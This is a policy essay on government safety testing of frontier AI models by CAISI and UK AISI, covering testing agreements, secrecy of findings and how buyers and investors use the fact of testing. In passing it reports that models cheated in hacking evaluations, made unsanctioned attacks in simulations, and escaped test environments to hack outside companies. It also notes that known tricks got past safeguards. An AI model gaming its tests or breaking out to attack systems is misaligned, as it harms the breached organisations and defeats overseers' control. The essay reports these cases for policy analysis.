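A hospital can't test a frontier AI model for dangerous capabilities the way a school can test a weapons scanner, by borrowing one and sending someone through it with a knife. To find out whether a model can break into a company's network or help someone make a pathogen, testers need specialist knowledge, secure computers and often a version of the model without its safeguards, which developers don't sell. CAISI and UK AISI have all three, so outsiders who worry about these dangers depend heavily on what the two institutes and the developers tell them.

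### From two agreements to five

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute got access to their major new models before and after release, and planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. According to MeriTalk, CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

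NIST says the agreements support information-sharing, voluntary product improvements, and a clear understanding within government of what AI can do and the state of international competition. Only the product improvements would directly make a product safer for its users. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that experts from across the government can take part in the evaluations and that some tests happen in classified environments. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the agreements, which suggests that the industry did not expect them to be very burdensome.

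Within a week, the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link first led to an error page and then to the center's site. The reason for the removal is unclear. NIST's website has a version of the announcement.

UK AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its arrangements are voluntary too. By the end of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere had memoranda with the British government that included commitments to work with UK AISI, and Google DeepMind had a research partnership with the institute.

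### What the testers cannot do

NIST's description of the US agreements includes no duty to publish, no pass mark and no power to block a release.

An official pass mark would be hard to set. In 2026, UK AISI found that how capable a model appears depends on how much computing power testers let it use. It also found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A pass mark would need rules on both, and every developer would have an interest in those rules.

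CAISI can't stop a release, but other parts of the government can restrict access to a model. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic disabled access to both, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). The administration feared that the models could reach Chinese or Russian intelligence services and help them carry out cyberattacks.

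Anthropic had been one of the first two companies to sign a testing agreement, but signing didn't protect it from the order. Even if the order had nothing to do with test results, other developers may now wonder whether officials would use such results against them. In Spence's signaling model, that risk would make joining a more informative signal of safety, because the risk is greatest for developers with the most dangerous AI systems. But a worried developer could also sign and then show the testers less.

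### The August framework and the September accord

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials had completed the voluntary framework for the government's new hacking tests by its August deadline. CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

President Trump's June order lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but doesn't mention the public. It also lets developers work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" that get a powerful model early. This could be commercially valuable because the partners may include banks and utilities that later become paying customers. A model qualifies by being good at hacking, so a developer could gain this advantage without showing that its safeguards work.

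On September 29, 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump. Its official name is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether these work, and create a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary, though its text says it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

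Trump told reporters that the companies in the voluntary AI accord would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The chemical industry tried something similar with Responsible Care, whose members improved no faster than other firms. An outside auditor could make the AI accord more effective, but that depends on what the auditor may examine and who learns the results.

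In December the companies agreed on dates with a White House task force, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported:

| Deadline | What each company has committed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timeline for technical safety controls |
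| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee |

The companies are due to hire auditors a month before they need to have standards for the auditors to check them against. An auditor could use that month to help write the standards, but would then be judging its own work. The companies have no deadline for finishing or publishing an audit. On January 1, a company could truthfully advertise that it has an independent safety auditor, even if the auditor hasn't examined anything.

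### Who the American testers answer to

CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. By then the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

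Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months before, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center.

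Critics fear that the White House could change or tone down findings to please the industry. Supporters think the center could gain more influence and money by being close to the president. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but outsiders could not tell if the findings are secret.

Political interference could also hurt a developer. Earlier in 2026 the administration labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A company that has quarreled with the White House might reasonably worry more than one on good terms with it about how officials there would use an unfavorable test result. Such interference would give buyers another reason to distrust an official's remark that a model had tested well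 or badly.

The United States has also reportedly asked developers to let American testers see new models before UK AISI does. If developers agree, UK AISI could have less time to test a model before its release. This matters to outsiders because UK AISI publishes more about American models than the American testers do.

### What the testers and companies have published

In 2024, the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and published detailed results for both. Since then, CAISI's most detailed public work has been on Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is 21 pages long. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives scores from two hacking tests.

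The table lists the main reports on individual models and some of the companies' own statements about government testing.

| Model | Publisher and date | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Anthropic, October 2024 | Both institutes had tested the model; no results |
| | Both institutes, November 2024 | Test results, including that publicly known tricks usually got past the safeguards the American testers tried |
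| o1 | OpenAI, December 2024 | Both institutes had tested a version of the model; no results |
| | Both institutes, December 2024 | Results on biology, hacking and software development |
| ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI, September 2025 | Flaws that government testers found and OpenAI fixed |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | UK AISI, November 2025 | Tests for misaligned behavior, including on an unreleased version of Opus 4.5 |
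| Claude Mythos Preview | UK AISI, spring 2026 | Significant improvement in multi-step cyberattacks |
| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI, spring 2026 | Second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI, September 2026 | More unsanctioned attacks in simulations than earlier OpenAI models |
| DeepSeek models | CAISI, September 2025 | Behind American models in performance, cost and security |
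| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI, late 2025 | Most capable Chinese model at its release |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, May 2026 | About eight months behind the frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | Similar overall to GPT-5.2; mixed results on safeguards and security |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Well behind the best American models at hacking; safeguards didn't prevent attempts |

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but the table includes only five reports from the center up to that point. Most of the evaluations are probably unpublished, though the exact number can't be determined because one report can cover several evaluations.

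Test results can also be published too late for early buyers. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on October 22, 2024, and the institutes published their results on November 19. OpenAI's o1 had been on sale for almost two weeks when its results appeared. The tests took place before release, but the first customers had only the companies' statements as evidence of them.

The 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows that American testers were once willing to publish an unflattering finding about a company that had volunteered for testing. UK AISI is still willing to do so, as its post on GPT-6 Astra shows. This openness does not seem to have driven developers away. Microsoft signed with UK AISI in May 2026, soon after the institute published its findings on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. However, those findings were mainly about the models' capabilities, and a developer may be happy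 for a government to describe its model as one of the strongest it has tested. Regular reports of broken safeguards might put off more companies.

A buyer also needs to know which kind of result a report contains. A high score for hacking shows what a model can do with its safeguards off, but not how often the version on sale would refuse a criminal's request or whether it would tell a nurse the wrong dose.

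### Fuller reports on models that never volunteered

In June 2026, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while the government implemented Trump's order, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo summarized. The officials worried that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models for the government.

The Associated Press later wrote that the center had stopped publishing its research, but that claim is too broad. NIST (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17, and the Kimi K3 report followed six days later. NIST's list of the center's publications also includes an entry for GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, which came out in August, and new guidance on testing methods. The list doesn't seem to include any report devoted to an American model since the one on o1 in December 2024. Reports on American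 participants' models therefore appear to have stopped about 18 months before the June instruction.

The center publishes fuller findings on foreign models whose developers did not volunteer them for testing than on participants' models. Its report on Kimi K3, for example, describes two tests. In the first, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. In the second, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in web browser software into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

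The American models were therefore much better at hacking, but the text of the report names only the Chinese models and gives the American results as averages. It also says that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, but gives no corresponding result for the other companies' models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities.

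This difference has ordinary explanations. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so CAISI can test one without the developer's permission and has no confidential information to protect. American developers share unreleased models on the understanding that the government will protect their secrets. Reports on Chinese models are also not necessarily hostile. NIST found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to manipulation than other Chinese open-weight models, but noted that users who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards.

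But the reports also have a competitive purpose. In *CAISI Letter*, Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) urged the White House to let the center publish and praised its work on DeepSeek for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". This advice is useful if the findings are right, but businesses also have to choose between American platforms, and CAISI has hardly helped them do that.

UK AISI provides a partial check on CAISI's comparisons with China. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. UK AISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The estimates don't contradict each other, because CAISI measured a broader set of abilities. But someone who read only CAISI's estimate might overestimate the gap in hacking, the ability that worries security officials most.

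A bank choosing between GLM-5.2 and an American model can read 21 pages by government specialists about GLM-5.2, but it may learn from CAISI only that the American developer has signed an agreement. If the bank counts the agreement in the American model's favor and the 21 pages against GLM-5.2, it is comparing one developer's participation in testing with findings about the other's model. The American model may well be safer, but the bank can't conclude that from these two facts.

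### Flaws found and fixed

The best evidence that government testing makes models safer comes from private exchanges between testers and developers. OpenAI described one in September 2025. CAISI had found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's computer accounts and the web. A skilled attacker could have used them to take control of systems the agent could access. OpenAI said it fixed the weaknesses within one business day of receiving the report.

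UK AISI examined the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping people make biological weapons. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led the company to change its software, how it enforces its rules, or the filters that detect dangerous requests. Anthropic reported that month that both institutes had tested successive versions of its safeguards. One of their discoveries led Anthropic to redesign part of the system, which probably helped more than blocking a single trick would have.

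These are treatment effects, because testers found a specific problem and told the developer, who then changed the product. The testers had access to internal versions and information that ordinary security researchers don't get, so others might have taken longer to find the same problems. The public benefited even though no one published the findings before the repairs.

The cases don't show how large the benefit was, or that participants' models are safer than those of other developers. Both companies chose which examples to describe, and neither had much reason to mention a warning it had ignored. Their own staff or paid outside testers might have found some of the flaws later. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but found the two weaknesses in the released product. This is a good argument for agreements that continue after release, as the American ones do, and a reason not to assume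 that a model tested before release has no serious flaws.

A model may also still have many weaknesses after the known ones are fixed. In February 2026, UK AISI described an automated way to defeat even the best-defended systems. The discovery was useful to developers, but it came after years of testing and repairs. A buyer would need to know how hard the current version of a model is to break, and can't learn that from a list of past repairs.

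### When nearly every developer has signed

In 2024, signing an agreement set OpenAI and Anthropic apart from other American developers. This could have meant that they took safety more seriously or that they were more eager for influence in Washington. By May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed too. Among large American developers, Meta is the most obvious absence from CAISI's announcements, but it signed the September accord.

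This is close to the pooling described in the section on economics, so a signature now hardly changes a buyer's estimate of how careful a company is, even if all five companies are careful.

Refusing to sign could still be informative, but with so few developers, one absence could have many causes, such as a dispute with the administration or a business mostly outside the United States. Chinese developers' absence isn't evidence of how careful they are, since nobody expects them to give unreleased models to American security agencies.

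Companies that sign agreements also differ in how they take part. NIST says developers "frequently" give CAISI models with fewer safeguards or none, which implies they don't always. One company might provide its strongest model two months before release and answer every question, while another provides a nearly finished product for a few days, yet both can say they work with CAISI. A company can say so on the day it signs, before the testers have seen any of its models.

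If outsiders knew about these differences, they could use them to tell careful developers from careless ones, because a developer whose models have many problems has more to lose from early access and delayed launches. The companies' reports sometimes describe the access they gave, but a buyer comparing five developers would need the same facts about each, preferably from the testers.

The auditors due to be hired by December 31 could also produce such differences. If all six companies in the accord hire one, having an auditor will be no more informative than having an agreement with CAISI. The auditors' conclusions might be more informative, particularly if each auditor also stated how much it had been able to check independently.

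### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Some secrecy is necessary. Disclosure could help hackers and scare off volunteers, and a developer needs time to repair a flaw before anyone reveals it. The repairs to ChatGPT Agent also depended on testers having unusually deep access. If testers lost that access because they published their findings, products could be less safe even though customers knew more about them.

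These reasons justify withholding methods and unrepaired flaws, but they are much weaker reasons for withholding whole reports. The Kimi K3 assessment gives success rates, the number of steps completed and the main limitations of the tests without explaining how to carry out an attack. UK AISI has published its conclusions about the hacking abilities of named American models in much the same way.

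The danger of helping attackers also can't fully explain why CAISI reports on Chinese models and not American ones. Criminals can run an open-weight model on their own computers and remove its safeguards, so a guide to its hacking abilities might be more useful to them than a guide to a closed model. An official could answer that criminals can already study an open-weight model themselves, while a report on an unreleased American model would tell them something new. This is a fair reason to delay the report until the model is released, but a weaker reason to withhold it afterward.

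Secrecy mainly hurts people who have to choose a model or insure against its failures, because they can't see whether a company fixed what the testers found. With cars, by contrast, federal researchers run crash tests and share the data with the public, according to the Associated Press story.

UK AISI already pools results across developers as a compromise. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines two years of testing to show how the technology is changing. Legislators deciding whether AI needs new rules can learn a lot from it, but a hospital choosing between two developers can't use an industry-wide trend to tell which has better safeguards.

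CAISI could tell buyers more without publishing anything that would help an attacker. After each release, it could list the version it tested, the test dates, the risks it examined, whether the developer removed the safeguards for the test, and whether any serious problem remained unfixed at launch. The last item would be the most valuable and the hardest to get developers to accept. The other four alone would let buyers distinguish a developer that submitted its latest model for two months of testing from one that only signed an agreement.

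## How AI companies, buyers and investors use the fact of government testing

CAISI has published almost nothing about individual American models, but their developers are free to mention its tests in announcements. Customers and investors therefore hear about government testing mostly from the companies that took part.

### What developers say about the tests

Five statements that three developers made between October 2024 and May 2026 show some of the range in how companies present government testing. Anthropic's announcement of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's report on o1 and Microsoft's post about its two agreements mention participation but give no results. The other two statements, from OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2025, describe weaknesses that government testers found and the company then repaired. None of the five gives a purely favorable finding or admits to a weakness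 that the company left in place.

These are prominent examples rather than a random sample, so the proportions are weak evidence of how developers usually write. A proper count would cover every announcement, model report and investor filing over a fixed period. Even that count could not show how many bad results companies left out, because outsiders don't know how many tests took place for any developer.

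The two accounts of repairs are more informative than Microsoft's post, but they also make good publicity, because a reader learns that the testers were competent and that the company listened.

A company can even gain the association without submitting a model, as Scale AI did with the chemistry benchmark that FedScoop covered.

### Signatures and conduct

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety testing, security and public trust. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence of compliance in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 answers. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

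OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The average was about 53%. Outsiders who knew only that a company had signed the same commitments as OpenAI therefore knew very little about what it had done to keep them.

They learned even less from membership in a government group. All 16 companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they all belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST had set up. This is complete pooling, since every company, OpenAI and Apple alike, could truthfully say it was a member.

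Testing agreements are less informative than they first appear. OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest totals, but each total included a point for sharing information with the government, which only they got because only they had agreements with the US institute. Without that question, OpenAI has 24 points out of 29 and Anthropic has 23, the same as Google, which had not yet signed an agreement.

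Companies that made the commitments in July 2023 scored 69% on average, compared with about 45% for those that followed in September. Early joiners also did better in the Climate Challenge. But the July companies were mostly large developers, and the commitments suited them best. Wang and colleagues point out that it makes little sense to ask a company that hardly develops models to guard model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

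The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that protected its model weights well but didn't disclose it got no points. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting weights, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but that can't be right, because none of the other five got full marks, so the average could be at most 20.8%.) Some high scores are just as hard to interpret. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they don't make models that produce either.

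*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written safety policies of 12 developers on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, yet by the end of 2025 both had memoranda with the British government that included working with UK AISI. A buyer who knew only about the memoranda could not have told the strongest policy from the weakest. However, the scores cover only written commitments, and a developer with a weak policy may still be careful in practice.

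### How one vendor reasons, and what public buyers receive

CallSphere sells AI agents that answer phone calls for clinics, salons and other businesses. It runs on other companies' models and considers a model's "CAISI status" when choosing one. CallSphere's *CAISI Adds Google, Microsoft, and xAI* states that models from developers with active CAISI agreements "clear that bar by default". It suggests that customers in regulated industries cite CAISI's evaluations when they vet a vendor, and advises buyers to ask whether a vendor's models are under an agreement.

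This reasoning has gaps because an agreement with CAISI doesn't show that CAISI has tested a model or that the model did well, and CAISI's tests focus on national security rather than patients' safety. CallSphere concedes that CAISI doesn't approve models or focus on harm to consumers, but still argues that testing "strengthens the case" that a model is fit to interact with patients.

The bar also excludes very little, because five of the largest American developers have agreements. CallSphere has a commercial interest in making its suppliers sound safe, and one vendor's post can't show that any customer was convinced. A procurement rule that required an agreement, or gave bidders extra points for having one, would be much better evidence that participation itself brings in sales.

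Research on public buyers shows why such a shortcut might appeal to them. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, asks vendors to fill in a "FactSheet" with 23 open questions about their AI system. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

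Vendors explained the purpose of their products well, but 21 of the 39 forms contained no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. None of the vendors that reported results had tested their products on publicly available data, so a city could not easily compare two products. One vendor told the researchers that it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form, which makes sense because the coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable registry.

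Vendors generally have to submit a FactSheet to join the coalition, and its reviewers mainly check that the form is complete. A vendor that reports nothing about accuracy can therefore take part on nearly the same terms as one that reports detailed results. This resembles a testing agreement without published findings, except that the vendor describes its own product and no public body examines it.

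Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies often fall back on outside certificates, such as ISO standards or SOC 2 (an audit of how a company protects data). These cover a company's general practices, and no comparable certificate exists for how a model behaves or whether it is biased. A buyer looking for one could easily accept "tested by the government" instead. The study doesn't show that buyers do this, because the researchers didn't examine whether vendors with a FactSheet, a certificate or a government test won more contracts.

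The forms also helped some officials when a vendor's answer was vague, because it prompted them to ask another question. One privacy specialist said that a vendor had answered as well as it could because it felt safe in the relationship. Government testing could help buyers in a similar way if they responded to a developer's mention of CAISI by asking what the testers found.

### What venture capitalists say they value

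The section on economics describes a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, which is the closest thing to direct evidence about AI investors. Reframe Venture ran the survey with ImpactVC and the Project Liberty Institute from September 2025 to February 2026. In March 2026 it published a white paper on the results by Oliver Nixon and E. Vromen, from which Papakonstantinou and colleagues took their figures.

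*Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) found that 73% of investors linked responsible AI to financial success, as did 83% of those with more than five years' experience. Nixon's own article in ImpactAlpha, *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, reports that only 14%, or about eight people, rated their ability to assess AI risks as good. While 74% felt confident about environmental, social and governance questions in general, only 27% felt they had the expertise for responsible AI. UK Private Capital (2026) adds that fewer than half included responsible AI in their due diligence, the checks investors make before they buy a stake.

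About half of the respondents expected the subject to come up when they next raised money from their own investors. A fund manager who expects the question but can't judge the answer would find it useful to have backed a start-up that has been through a government program. This is an inference, because none of the published figures concerns government testing and the survey recorded opinions rather than investments.

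The organizers also have a stake in the result. Reframe Venture offers training and a due diligence tool for responsible AI, and the Project Liberty Institute promotes investment in trustworthy technology. Investors who answer their survey may care about the subject more than most investors do. This makes the 73% less reliable than the 14%, because investors with no interest in responsible AI are unlikely to have rated their own skills higher.

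### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Taking part in government testing evidently did not secure Anthropic a good reputation with the government itself. The company signed an agreement with the US institute in 2024. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Government lawyers called the company an "unacceptable risk to national security" in a court filing the next month, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*.

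A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

The designation is weaker evidence against a halo effect than it looks. The dispute began because Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and test findings played no known part in it. The case shows that cooperating with one federal agency doesn't protect a company from another, but it doesn't show whether a hospital or a bank thinks better of a company for cooperating.

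Anthropic warned prospective investors that the conflict could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and could lead customers to delay purchases or buy nothing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), so the company was presumably most concerned about its commercial customers.

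If a government's disapproval can deter commercial customers, its apparent approval might attract them. But a company preparing to sell shares has a strong reason to list anything that could go wrong, because investors may sue over a risk it left out. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites finance professor Jay Ritter as saying that long lists of risks are common in such filings. The warning shows what Anthropic's lawyers thought possible, but doesn't report any lost sales.

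The designation did not obviously alarm investors. By early June, a few months later, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI start-up and was worth nearly $1 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. Rolfes (2026), an analyst at PitchBook, gave Anthropic 8.2 out of 10 for quality that month and OpenAI 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers.

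OpenAI signed a testing agreement at the same time as Anthropic, so the agreements can't explain why investors came to value one company more than the other. The designation may still have hurt Anthropic, since nobody knows what the company would have been worth without it. A customer that also sells to the Pentagon might have dropped Anthropic to protect its own contracts, whatever it thought of Anthropic's safety.

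### Agents that broke into other companies' systems

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from test environments and hacked into outside systems. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed such incidents, and a CBS News headline described one of Anthropic's as the fourth of its kind. Stanciuc noted that the White House completed the framework for its voluntary hacking tests only weeks after agents had breached companies. Bloomberg reported on December 4, according to Reuters, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month.

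These two companies were the first to sign American testing agreements, but the agreements did not prevent serious failures. These failures don't show that the companies are less safe than developers that signed later or not at all. Companies that run more agents have more chances of an incident, and those that look for incidents and disclose them will appear to have more.

It's hard to tell whether customers or investors reacted. The valuations from June came before the incidents, so they aren't evidence that investors ignored the incidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company's rapid growth slowed in the third quarter, which would fit customers losing confidence. But the slowdown could also have other causes, since in June the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models temporarily, and competitors had released new ones. Mowshowitz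 thought that growth was probably picking up again in the fourth quarter.

Even a clear drop in sales after an incident would not show whether testing agreements affect a developer's reputation. An agreement might make the drop smaller, because customers who trust the testers assume that someone is watching the developer. It might also make the drop larger, because customers feel misled. To separate these effects, a researcher would need to compare the developer with a similar one that had a similar incident but no agreement.

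### Why share prices can't settle the question

A common way to measure an announcement's value is to see how far the company's share price moves that day, after subtracting the movement of the whole market. Anthropic and OpenAI had no public share price when they signed their agreements in 2024. Microsoft did when it announced its agreements in May 2026, but it is too large for the method to work.

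Suppose, in round numbers, that such a company is worth $3 trillion and that its shares typically move by 1.5% a day for reasons unrelated to the overall market. A typical daily movement would then change the company's value by $45 billion. If the agreements made the company $3 billion more valuable, which would be a very large reward for a voluntary test, its shares would rise by 0.1%, or one-fifteenth of their typical daily movement.

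The effect would have to be about 4.2%, or $126 billion, to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual level of statistical significance. That is about 2.8 times the typical daily movement. Averaging many announcements would make smaller effects detectable, because random movements tend to cancel out, but detecting an effect of 0.1% would take about 1,800 announcements. CAISI has announced agreements with five developers, three of them on the same day.

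A smaller company would gain more in proportion to its size, but its share price may be unreliable for other reasons, such as thin trading in the case of Thruvision. Sales data are also hard to interpret, because almost every large American developer has an agreement, which leaves few for comparison, and because most of the findings are secret.

### An experiment with buyers

An experiment could get around both problems, because the researcher would decide which models had been tested and what buyers knew about the results. The participants should be people who buy software for hospitals, cities or companies. Each would read about one fictional model, with the same price, features and documentation in every version. Only the sentence about testing would change:

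| Group | What buyers read about government testing |
|---|---|
| No mention | Nothing |
| Hidden findings | A government institute tested the model before release and has not published the results |
| Good findings | The institute tested the model and found no serious weaknesses |
| Bad findings | The institute tested the model and found a serious weakness that remained at release |

The buyers would then say how much they would pay for the model, whether they would shortlist it and how likely they think a serious failure is within a year. They should also be able to request more documents, which would show how many ask for the test results unprompted.

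If buyers paid more for the model with hidden test findings than for the one with no mention of testing, they would be rewarding participation. If they paid nearly as much for it as for the model with good findings, they would probably be reading "tested" as "passed". The price gap between the models with good and bad findings would show how much buyers care about results they can see. The description that omits testing shouldn't say that nobody has tested the model, because that could sound like a warning. The same problem spoiled the choice between two drugs in the breakthrough study.

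These four groups can't show whether buyers are making a mistake, because careful developers might be more likely to volunteer. Two more groups would solve this. The researcher would tell both that half of all models are safe, that the institute chose at random which ones to test, and that it told nobody the results before release. One group would read about a tested model, with the findings hidden, and the other about an untested one. Being tested would then give no information about safety, so the right answer would be 50% for both models. Any extra trust in the tested model would be a halo effect.

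The experiment would need about 150 buyers per group to detect a difference of eight percentage points in their estimates, if individual estimates typically vary by 25 points. Six groups would require about 900 purchasing officers, which is a lot, but the GovAI Coalition alone has more than 600 member organizations, and many of them must employ several.

Buyers may behave differently when spending real money, and in large organizations a committee usually decides after consulting lawyers and engineers. A city could check the results against its own records by comparing officials' scores for bids that mentioned government testing with their scores for similar bids that didn't.
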